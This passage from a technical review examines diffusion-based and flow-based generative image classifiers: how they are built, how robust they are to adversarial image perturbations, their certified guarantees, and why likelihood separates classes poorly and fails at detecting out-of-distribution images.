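As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls and $\sigma_t$ grows, so $x_1$ is almost clean and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)$ receives the noisy image, the noise level and the label, and predicts the noise. Training minimizes the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts.

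The squared error is connected to the likelihood through the ELBO. The noisy versions $x_1, \dots, x_T$ take the place of a variational autoencoder's latent code. The encoder is a fixed rule that adds noise, and the decoder removes the noise in $T$ small steps. The bound becomes

$$\log p(x|y) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\log p(x|x_1,y) - \sum_{t=2}^{T} D_{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x)\,\|\,p(x_{t-1}|x_t,y)\big)\Big] - D_{KL}\big(q(x_T|x)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big).$$

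Each term in the sum compares two guesses about the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The distribution $q$ uses the original image, while $p$ has only the noisy image and the label. Both are normal distributions, and if they have the same variance $s^2$, their KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s^2$. The means differ only because the network has to predict the noise, so each term is a weight times the squared prediction error. The last term is the same for every label, and the first is small enough to ignore. This leaves

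$$\log p(x|y) \gtrsim -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\rVert^2\big] + C.$$

Researchers usually set every weight $w_t$ to 1, which improves the generated images but means that the average is no longer exactly a bound on the likelihood. Departing from the theory seems to help classification too. When the same team later tested several sets of weights for a related classifier, the weights derived from the bound performed worst. The derivation is therefore a good reason to expect denoising errors to reveal the class, but the classifier does not strictly compare likelihoods.

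### Choosing the label that denoises best

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turn this score into a classifier with a short loop:

1. Draw a noise level and some noise, and add the noise to the image.
2. For each label, predict the noise and record the squared error.
3. Repeat with new draws, and average the errors for each label.
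4. Choose the label with the smallest average.

Take an image of two pixels, with brightness 0.8 and 0.2. Let $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ be 0.8 and $\sigma_t$ be 0.6, and let the noise be (1, −0.5). The noisy image is then (1.24, −0.14). Suppose the network predicts the noise (0.8, −0.3) for the label "cat" and (0.7, −0.3) for "dog". The squared errors are 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for cat and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 for dog.

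Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives the picture (0.95, 0.05) for cat and about (1.03, 0.05) for dog, and the cat picture is closer to the original. Like ABS, the classifier compares the image with a picture from each class model, but the diffusion model produces its picture from a noisy copy of the image, so it doesn't need to search for a latent code.

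The next table adds two more draws, with invented errors.

| Draw | Error for cat | Error for dog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The errors vary far more between draws than between labels. A classifier that happened to use draw 2 for cat and draw 1 for dog would choose dog by a wide margin. Using the same noise for every label prevents this, because a draw that is hard to denoise raises both errors together. For two errors $A$ and $B$,

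$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B),$$

and shared noise makes the covariance large. In the table, each label's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.25, but their difference has one of only 0.01. With separate noise for each label, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.36, and it would take roughly 1,300 draws to match the precision of one shared draw. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, where the error varied wildly between draws but the gap between "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier.

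Even with shared noise, the method is slow. One draw at each of 1,000 noise levels takes 10,000 network evaluations for ten classes and a million for 1,000 classes, while an ordinary classifier needs one evaluation regardless of the number of classes. The team therefore drops unlikely labels early. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, they try each label 25 times, keep the best five and try those another 225 times. This reduces the number of evaluations from 9,250 to 2,050, which take 18 seconds per image on one graphics card. With 1,000 ImageNet classes and a large text-to-image model, a single image still takes about 1,000 seconds, so classifying the 50,000 standard validation images on one card would take about 19 months.

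When the team used only one noise level on the pet images, accuracy was highest near the middle of the range. With very little noise, the network can restore the image almost equally well under any label, and with too much noise, little of the animal remains. Spreading the draws evenly over all levels worked best overall.

### Moving the image before classifying it

The plain diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues was 93.55% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 76.95% under attacks within an L2 distance of 0.5, and to 35.94% under L-infinity attacks, which could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. ABS had the same weakness under L-infinity on MNIST, and for a similar reason, since both classifiers score squared errors. The L-infinity limit also allows larger changes, because changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74.

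The researchers argue that the fault lies in the trained model. They derived the best possible diffusion model for a fixed set of images and found that it classifies much like a nearest-neighbour method, by comparing the input with a weighted average of the stored images of each class. This ideal classifier kept 100% accuracy under both attacks. However, they define the ideal model as the one with the lowest error on the training and test images together, so it has effectively memorized the test images with their labels. A slightly altered test image is still closest to its original. The 100% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a better model would also be robust on unseen images.

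Their practical remedy is a step called *likelihood maximization*. The trained model had much larger denoising errors on adversarial images than the ideal one, so they first move the input to a nearby image that the model denoises better:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_\infty \le \eta.$$

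The network gets no label here, because the correct label is unknown. The nearest more probable image should belong to the right class, since an adversarial image usually lies close to a real image of that class. The search takes five gradient steps and may change each pixel value by up to $\eta = 8/255$. A smaller limit would prevent it from undoing the attack, while a larger one could let the image drift into another class. The diffusion classifier then labels the moved image. The search and the classifier together form the *Robust Diffusion Classifier* (RDC).

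Two changes make RDC faster. Each step of the search uses one random noise level instead of averaging over all of them, and a modified last layer predicts the noise for all ten labels at once. With $T$ noise levels, $K$ labels and $N$ search steps, the number of network evaluations falls from $NT + KT$ to $N + T$. The time per image falls from 12.26 to 1.43 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. Using fewer noise levels would save more time and barely affect accuracy on unaltered images, but it would significantly lower robust accuracy.

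The all-labels network was hard to train. When the researchers trained it only to denoise, it reached just 60% accuracy because its predictions for different labels were nearly identical. Training it directly to classify raised accuracy to 82.48%, but accuracy was 0% under attack and the images it generated looked like noise. The researchers finally trained it to copy the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model.

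The failed version trained directly to classify serves as a control. It had the same architecture as the successful version and added the same kind of noise at test time, so these features are not enough to explain RDC's robustness. The researchers suggest that a network learns robust features because it has to remove noise. The control's failure also shows that their attacks can break a classifier of this design, but it does not show that the attacks find every adversarial example for the version that learned to denoise.

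### The comparison with adversarial training

The next table gives results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The two adversarially trained networks, one for L-infinity changes and the other for L2 changes, were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The last column shows accuracy under an attack that warps the image instead of changing pixel values independently.

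| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Likelihood maximization, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
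| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

RDC leads by 4.77 percentage points under L-infinity and comes second under L2, although it was not trained on adversarial images. Each adversarially trained network is much weaker against the distance it was not trained on, so if the figures are right, a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would prefer RDC. A slower version that evaluates each label separately did better still, scoring 80.07% under L-infinity and 84.76% under L2. With only 512 test images, each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the fast version's L-infinity lead is suggestive but not decisive.

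RDC also led on other datasets, but these tests used fewer images. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, its accuracy under attack was 53.12%, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 images from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, RDC led by less than two percentage points.

The warping results are harder to believe. The attack did not lower the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy and barely affected an ordinary classifier protected by likelihood maximization, yet it broke the adversarially trained networks almost completely. Even a robust classifier would normally misclassify at least a few borderline images under attack, so the attack may not have worked properly on these defenses. The paper reports an average lead of more than 30 points over earlier methods, but without the warping column, RDC's average lead over the L-infinity network is 8.5 points.

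### How hard the attackers tried

The team attacked RDC with AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks that needs no tuning. The main obstacle was the likelihood-maximization step, which itself follows a gradient, so attacking it exactly requires second derivatives and a great deal of memory. Their default attack therefore used a shortcut from Athalye and colleagues, computing the gradient as if the step returned the image unchanged. The 75.67% figure comes from this attack.

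To check the shortcut, they computed exact gradients for a version with only one search step. Robust accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with the shortcut, a difference of two images. The shortcut was nearly as good for one step, but it ignores more of the defense in the full five-step version, where they could not run the exact attack.

A second adaptive attack looked for images that were both misclassified and easy to denoise, so that likelihood maximization would change them little. The loss term for easy denoising was given a weight of 0, 1 or 10, and the attack counted as successful if any of the three worked. RDC's accuracy was 77.54%, higher than under the default attack. Since a weight of 0 removes the extra term, the default attack's greater success must have come from some other difference, perhaps the additional loss functions in AutoAttack. A third attack tried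 to match the class scores of an ordinary image from another class. Accuracy under it was 90.04%, no lower than with no attack.

The researchers also looked for signs of gradient masking. Gradients from repeated runs were about 98% similar in direction and as large as those of adversarially trained networks. RDC's accuracy on 64 images stayed at 68.75% with averaging over 1, 5 or 10 random runs. These results are good evidence that the diffusion classifier's own gradients are usable.

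The likelihood-maximization step remains the weak point of the case. Used before an ordinary classifier, it gave a robust accuracy of 2.34% when it averaged over all noise levels and 71.68% when each step used a single random level. Chen and colleagues explain that randomness smooths out the irregularities that adversarial examples exploit, but one would also expect a rise of this size if randomness hindered the attack. RDC depends less on likelihood maximization, which raised the accuracy of the version with a separate evaluation for each label only from 73.24% to 80.07%.

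Their tests of DiffPure show that measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. The DiffPure paper reported 71.29% robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks, and they reduced it to 44.53% by computing exact gradients and taking larger steps. RDC has not yet been tested against an attack that computes exact gradients through all five of its steps.

### Certificates instead of attacks

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) set out to prove robustness against any attack. Their argument starts from the fact that an average over Gaussian noise cannot change abruptly. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points. If the attacker moves the image slightly, the whole cloud moves with it, and the old and new clouds still overlap almost entirely. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacker moves the image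 by 0.1, the clouds overlap by about 92%, so the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.08, however erratic the network is.

A diffusion classifier's score is made of such averages. For images with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1 and a network with outputs in the same range, the team derive

$$\big|p(y|x+\delta)-p(y|x)\big| \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2, \qquad L = \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}+\tfrac{2}{\sqrt D}\right)\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

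If the correct class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the same reasoning as for ABS shows that no change shorter than $(p_A-p_B)/2L$ can alter the classifier's prediction.

The resulting guarantee is tiny. Even a completely confident classifier could not have a certified distance above 0.39, and the average for the original diffusion classifier was 0.0002. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness step already gives an L2 distance of 0.004, about 20 times that average. The guarantee is so small because the ratio $w_t/\sigma_t$ in the formula is largest at low noise levels, which provide very little smoothing. Ignoring every noise level up to 0.5 raised the average to 0.156, but the researchers warn that this may make the classifier less robust in reality, because it then uses only very noisy images.

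They obtained much better guarantees with randomized smoothing, which takes the most common label among many noisy copies of the image. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the shares of copies with the winning label and the runner-up, the guaranteed distance is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

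Smoothing works only if the classifier can label noisy images, and the basic diffusion classifier is designed for clean ones, so the team derived a bound on the likelihood of an image that is already noisy. In their best version, the network first denoises the noisy copy once without a label. The classifier then adds more noise, denoises the result under each label and chooses the label whose denoised images are closest to the one produced without a label. In the table below, DensePure is an earlier method that denoises with a diffusion model and then uses an ordinary classifier. Each figure is the share of 512 images that the method classifies correctly with a guarantee at the stated L2 distance.

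| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| **ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels** | | | | |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| DensePure | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |

Unlike robust accuracy under attack, these figures cannot fall under a better attack, except for a 0.1% chance per image of an error from random sampling. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion classifier beat DensePure even though DensePure used extra training data. But randomized smoothing can certify any classifier that classifies noisy images well, so most of the guarantee comes from the smoothing. The generative part adds one to six points on CIFAR-10 and nine to fourteen on ImageNet.

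The certificates also do not cover RDC's main result, because they apply to a different classifier and to L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee for L2 changes of up to 0.5 protects against L-infinity changes of only about 2/255, a quarter of the limit at which RDC kept 75.67% accuracy.

Classifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels should take 100 million network evaluations (10,000 × 1,000 × 10), although the paper gives the figure as a billion. Using the same noise for all labels reduces the number of noise levels needed to as few as eight without losing accuracy, and on ImageNet, discarding unlikely labels early reduces the computation further. Chen and colleagues still describe the benefits as mainly theoretical.

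### What diffusion classifiers do well without an attacker

Diffusion classifiers also have advantages unrelated to attacks. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion accepts any description as a label, so it can sort images into classes without having been given labelled examples of them, which is called *zero-shot classification*. To distinguish two breeds of dog, one denoises the photograph with each breed's name as the text and compares the errors. Li and colleagues report that this works better than other ways of using the knowledge in a diffusion model, but still less well than discriminative models. However, their method beat the best discriminative models on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match two captions containing the same words in a different order to the right images.

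The same method reached 79.1% accuracy with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet's own labels, more than any of the ImageNet flows of Mackowiak and colleagues. This result answers the old objection that a generative classifier has to be inaccurate on photographs, but the method is still slow.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) examines another weakness of discriminative training, which is that it can teach a network to rely on shortcuts. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the network can learn to recognize grass, and it will fail on a cow on a beach. The study compares discriminative classifiers with generative ones built from diffusion models for images and from models that predict text piece by piece for text. It reports that the generative classifiers cope better with realistic changes of this kind as they scale up. They need no extra stage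 of training and no advance knowledge of which shortcuts to avoid.

The proposed explanation for why generative classifiers resist shortcuts is that they have to model the whole input, which is also the basis for the hope that they resist adversarial attacks. They can still be misled by a background, because a model of cow photographs also learns that sand is unlikely around a cow, and a beach fills more pixels than the animal. Resistance to shortcuts also doesn't imply resistance to attacks, since an attacker chooses the worst change available rather than one that is merely unfamiliar, such as a new location.

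### Speed and a different use for the same models

The computation they require has kept diffusion classifiers out of the usual comparisons. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that this computation still grows with the number of classes, which limits full evaluation on datasets like ImageNet. RDC also uses randomness and runs an optimization at test time. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defenses that do either, because adaptive attacks often break them and evaluating them fairly takes more care.

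Huang's team instead use diffusion models to improve adversarial training, so the extra computation happens during training. Earlier researchers had added millions of generated images to the training set. Huang's team also train the classifier to produce internal features similar to those of a diffusion model. They report higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both with and without attacks.

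They also tested how robust the features of a denoising model are without adversarial training. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of a fixed diffusion model and used the same noise every time, so randomness could not hinder the attack. The features withstood small changes better than those of an ordinary network and depended less on fine pixel detail, as one would expect of a network that has learned to ignore noise. Against larger changes, they were not competitive with adversarial training. The test did not compare denoising errors across labels, so it is not a direct test of diffusion classifiers. It supports only a modest version of the claim that learning to denoise makes a network robust.

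## Why likelihood separates the classes of natural images poorly

Advocates of diffusion classifiers blame the earlier failures on weak models, while sceptics blame likelihood itself. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that a model raises its likelihood mostly by predicting details that have nothing to do with the class. A model can therefore fit photographs well and still be easy to fool. They conclude that modelling image densities and classifying robustly may be fundamentally incompatible.

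### How little the label contributes

A model of images and labels together pays for each image in two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y|x).$$

The first part is the number of bits needed to encode the image, and the second is the number needed to encode its label given the image. If a model has learned nothing about the classes, it can give all ten labels equal probability, and encoding the label then takes 3.3 bits. Perfect knowledge of the classes would save at most those 3.3 bits.

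The most accurate flow that Fetaya's team trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.53 bits per dimension, or about 10,800 bits per image. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, so it accounts for at most 0.03% of the total.

On MNIST, the same kind of flow scored 1.00 bits per dimension. With the digits padded to 32 × 32 pixels, each image took about 1,020 bits to encode. The label made up 0.3% of that, ten times the share on CIFAR-10 but still tiny.

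The loss also favors models that spread probability across the labels. If a model gives the correct label a probability of one in a thousand, its loss is 10 bits, three times the loss from giving every label equal probability, and the loss grows without limit as the correct label's probability approaches zero. A model that can't identify the class reliably therefore gets a lower loss by keeping the label probabilities nearly equal and improving its prediction of details such as fur and sky. This may explain why other researchers had found that giving a density model the label hardly improves its likelihood and sometimes makes it slightly worse.

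### Why a wrong label does not look like an outlier

A generative classifier is supposed to have a second line of defense. If an attacker pushes a cat into the dog class, the image should fit the dog model badly, and a detector should be able to reject it. Fetaya and colleagues calculated how large the difference between the classes has to be. With $C$ classes, the correct one has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if its log-likelihood exceeds each of the others by

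$$\log C + \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

For ten classes and 99.999% confidence, this is 2.3 + 11.5, or 13.8 nats. Their paper gives about 6, which is the result in base-10 logarithms. The larger number does not weaken their argument, because a whole CIFAR-10 image takes about 7,500 nats to encode. Spread over the whole image, 13.8 nats is only 0.0065 bits per dimension.

The detector rejected CIFAR-10 images that scored worse than 4.0 bits per dimension. An image with a typical score of 3.54 under the right label would score about 3.55 under the wrong one, even if the classifier gave the right label a probability of 99.999%. The wrong label would have to add 1,400 bits to cross the threshold, which corresponds to a posterior probability of about $10^{-425}$ for that label. Scores of real photographs often differ by that much, and more than a fifth of the unaltered test images scored above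 4.0 with their correct labels.

This calculation shows that a threshold on likelihood can't detect a wrong label, but it doesn't show that labels are easy to change. Discriminative networks also separate classes by differences of a few nats, and any term the class models share cancels out of the posterior. How easily an attacker can change the label depends on how quickly the difference between the class scores changes with the pixels, and the only way to measure that is to attack the classifier.

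### Flows with a classification loss, under attack

Fetaya's team tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow, which they modified to give each class its own normal distribution in latent space. They trained one version on class likelihood alone. For a second, reweighted version, they added a heavily weighted classification loss, much as Ardizzone and colleagues later did. For a third version, the split prior, they reserved a small part of the latent code for the class, so the classification loss did not have to act on every dimension. They also trained PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it.

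| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | |
| Flow, class likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Flow, reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| Flow, split prior | 99.3% | 1.00 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | |
| Flow, class likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow, reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Flow, split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| PixelCNN++, class likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, reweighted | 85.8% | 3.34 |

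On CIFAR-10, adding the classification loss raised the flow's accuracy by 26 percentage points but increased the number of bits needed to encode each image by about 215. The PixelCNN++ trained on likelihood alone modelled the images better than any of the flows but was by far the worst classifier. On MNIST, training on likelihood alone was nearly enough for good classification.

The team then attacked the reweighted and split flows, first targeting only the classifier and then the classifier and detector together. To target both, they added a penalty to the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack whenever the detector would reject the image. They modified the Boundary Attack by treating "non-image" as an eleventh class and starting from a real image of the target class, because the detector always rejects random noise, the attack's usual starting point. The table gives the results for the reweighted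 flow within an L2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, undetected errors | MNIST, all errors | CIFAR-10, undetected errors | CIFAR-10, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, classifier only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Boundary, classifier only | 43% | 82% | 67% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, classifier and detector | 17% | 100% | 6% | 99% |
| Boundary, classifier and detector | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

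The modified Boundary Attack never succeeded on MNIST but always succeeded on CIFAR-10, with changes much smaller than 0.5, the usual limit in tests of L2 robustness. Fetaya and colleagues take this as evidence that generative classifiers can be robust on digits and still fail completely on photographs.

The failure on CIFAR-10 is convincing because a successful attack proves it. The claim about MNIST is much weaker. The unmodified Boundary Attack fooled the flow without being detected on 43% of digits within the same distance. An attack designed to evade the detector as well should do at least as well, so its 0% success rate shows that it failed to find adversarial examples that existed. The flow's labels were not robust either, since the Carlini–Wagner attack changed every one of them. ABS kept 80% accuracy at this distance under its designers' attacks. The flow did better on MNIST than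 on CIFAR-10, but only at detecting some attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack had full access to the gradients but evaded the detector on 6% of images, while the Boundary Attack used only predicted labels and evaded it on all of them. Resisting the Carlini–Wagner attack therefore does not show that a detector resists other attacks. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had found their generative classifiers robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, but Fetaya's team point out that Li and colleagues never ran the Boundary Attack.

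### Between two images

The modified attack has to travel from an image of one class to an image of another without the detector noticing. Fetaya and colleagues therefore examined the images along the way. For images $x_0$ and $x_1$ from different classes, they computed

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_0$$

at 100 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A half-and-half mixture looks like a double exposure, and a good model of either class should find it improbable.

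On MNIST, the likelihood fell along mixtures of two digits, and the detector accepted every mixture in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every mixture in all 1,179 pairs. The CIFAR-10 mixtures were slightly more likely on average than the real photographs, and the predicted class changed smoothly from one photograph's class to the other's. The Boundary Attack could therefore move between classes without entering a region of low likelihood.

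Contrast may be one reason. Averaging two unrelated photographs halves the variance of their pixel values, and flows tend to assign higher likelihoods to low-contrast images. Mixing two digits also lowers the contrast, but it produces half-grey strokes, which are very rare in MNIST.

The flaw can't fully explain why the attacks succeeded, because the diffusion classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues does not have it and still failed.

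Fetaya's team built a dataset midway between digits and photographs to find out why the two behave so differently. They replaced the black background of each MNIST digit with a random CIFAR-10 image, shrunk and converted to greyscale. The same pixels still identify the digit, but the model must also predict a photograph. The team controlled how hard that was by blurring the backgrounds.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
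|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the flow classified 98% of the digits correctly but still gave high likelihoods to mixtures between images, as it had on CIFAR-10. Neither low accuracy nor a larger number of pixels therefore explains the flaw. Fetaya and colleagues attribute it to variation that the label does not explain. A model can predict most pixels of an MNIST 7 from the average 7, but the label "cat" gives it little information about where the cat is in a photograph, how it is sitting or what is behind it.

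This is the paper's best evidence on the cause of the difference, but the paper reports only interpolations for these images and no attacks. It therefore doesn't show whether the new backgrounds also made the digits easier to misclassify.

### A near-perfect model that is easy to fool

Fetaya and colleagues prove that a better density model need not solve these problems. They use an artificial dataset with two equally common classes of points in $d$-dimensional space. Nearly all points of class 0 lie in a thin shell between distances 1 and $1+\Delta$ from the origin, but a small share $\lambda_1$ lies inside the ball of radius 1. Nearly all points of class 1 lie in a shell between distances 2 and 3, and an even smaller share $\lambda_2$ lies inside the same ball. The points within each region are spread evenly.

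The model describes class 1 exactly. Its only error is to spread class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius $1+\Delta$, including the inner ball of radius 1, which contains no points of class 0. In high dimensions this error barely affects the likelihood, because almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The inner ball takes up a fraction $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$ of the larger one, or about one part in 190 million when $\Delta = 0.1$ and $d = 200$.

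Let $\lambda_1$ be 1/1,000 and $\lambda_2$ be 1/100,000. Inside the inner ball, class 0 is really 100 times as common as class 1, so the correct posterior is

$$p(0|x) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2} \approx 0.99.$$

The model puts far too little of class 0 there and computes

$$q(0|x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_2(1+\Delta)^d} \approx \frac{1}{1+1{,}900} \approx 0.0005.$$

The model therefore classifies the input as class 1 with 99.95% confidence. It still does very well on ordinary tests, misclassifying one point in 2,000 and reaching an average log-likelihood within 0.006 nats of the best possible.

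An attacker can nevertheless fool the model on almost half of all points. Any point of class 0 in the thin shell is at most 0.1 from the inner ball. If the attacker moves it just inside the ball, the true probability of class 0 is still 99%, but the model assigns high probability to the wrong class. The model's density is also 1,900 times higher inside the ball than in the shell, so a detector that rejects improbable inputs will accept the altered point. Raising $d$ can make both the model's error and the distance $\Delta$ arbitrarily small.

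The example refutes the idea that a small enough error in the density guarantees robustness, but it does not show how often real models fail this way. Fetaya and colleagues chose the geometry to make the proof work, and they note that the construction depends on the data rather than on any learning method. Nobody has shown that photographs are arranged like these shells or that trained models make this particular mistake. The attacks evade a detector that rejects only low likelihoods, but a test that also rejects unusually high ones, like the one Mackowiak and colleagues used with their ImageNet flow, would catch them and would wrongly reject only one real point in 2,000.

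### Foreign images that score better than real ones

Detection by likelihood had already proved unreliable on images that no attacker had altered. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The CIFAR-10 test images scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. A typical house number therefore took about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than a typical CIFAR-10 image, a difference a thousand times the information in the label. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

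A flow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN behaved the same way, and averaging five flows did not help. Giving each class its own distribution in latent space does not help either. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows* (2019), a flow of that kind trained on clothing still assigned higher likelihood to the digits. The effect is not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

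Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the higher likelihood of house numbers to their lower variance. Suppose a model describes each of 3,072 pixel values with a standard normal distribution. A second dataset with the same mean and half the variance would get an average log-likelihood 768 nats higher, because its values lie closer to the peak. They derived a similar approximation for flows whose determinant is the same for every image. It predicts that house numbers will score better than CIFAR-10 whatever the flow's weights are, because the two datasets have similar means and the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. Consistent with this explanation, moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. The derivation is only a local approximation and does not cover flows whose determinant varies between images.

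Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, point to complexity instead. They made random noise progressively simpler by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose at every step. Across many datasets, the likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the compressed image file. They therefore proposed subtracting the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension:

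$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x).$$

A high score means that a general-purpose compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. Suppose the model uses 2.4 bits per dimension to encode a house number and the compressor uses 2.0, while for a CIFAR-10 image they use 3.5 and 4.0. The house number then scores 0.4 and the CIFAR-10 image −0.5, so the score correctly marks the house number as more foreign.

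For models trained on CIFAR-10, the next table gives the probability that a foreign image looks more suspicious than one from the training set. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Foreign images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Celebrity faces | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
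| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |

The correction nearly solves the problem for simple images. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) interprets this as support for judging realism by comparing a model's probability with compressed size. But with PixelCNN++, the corrected score could hardly distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of the same size and style showing other objects. A classifier has to distinguish images like these, which differ in content and little else.

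*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the problem in flows to their coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves half of the pixels unchanged and transforms the other half. To reach a high likelihood, it has to predict the transformed half from the unchanged half, so that it can magnify the small remaining error without producing an improbable code. Often it only needs to copy neighbouring pixels, which works for both clothing and digits. When the researchers hid whole halves of the image, copying neighbours was no longer enough, and the first layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half for the next layer to use. This let a flow trained only on clothing reproduce half of a handwritten 7 almost perfectly.

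*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) examines why these models never generate the foreign images to which they assign such high density. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. If a region contains 1% of the probability of another but only a thousandth of its volume, its density is ten times as high. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones and so occupy thinner regions. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues used estimates of this thinness to improve the detection of foreign images with both flows and diffusion models.

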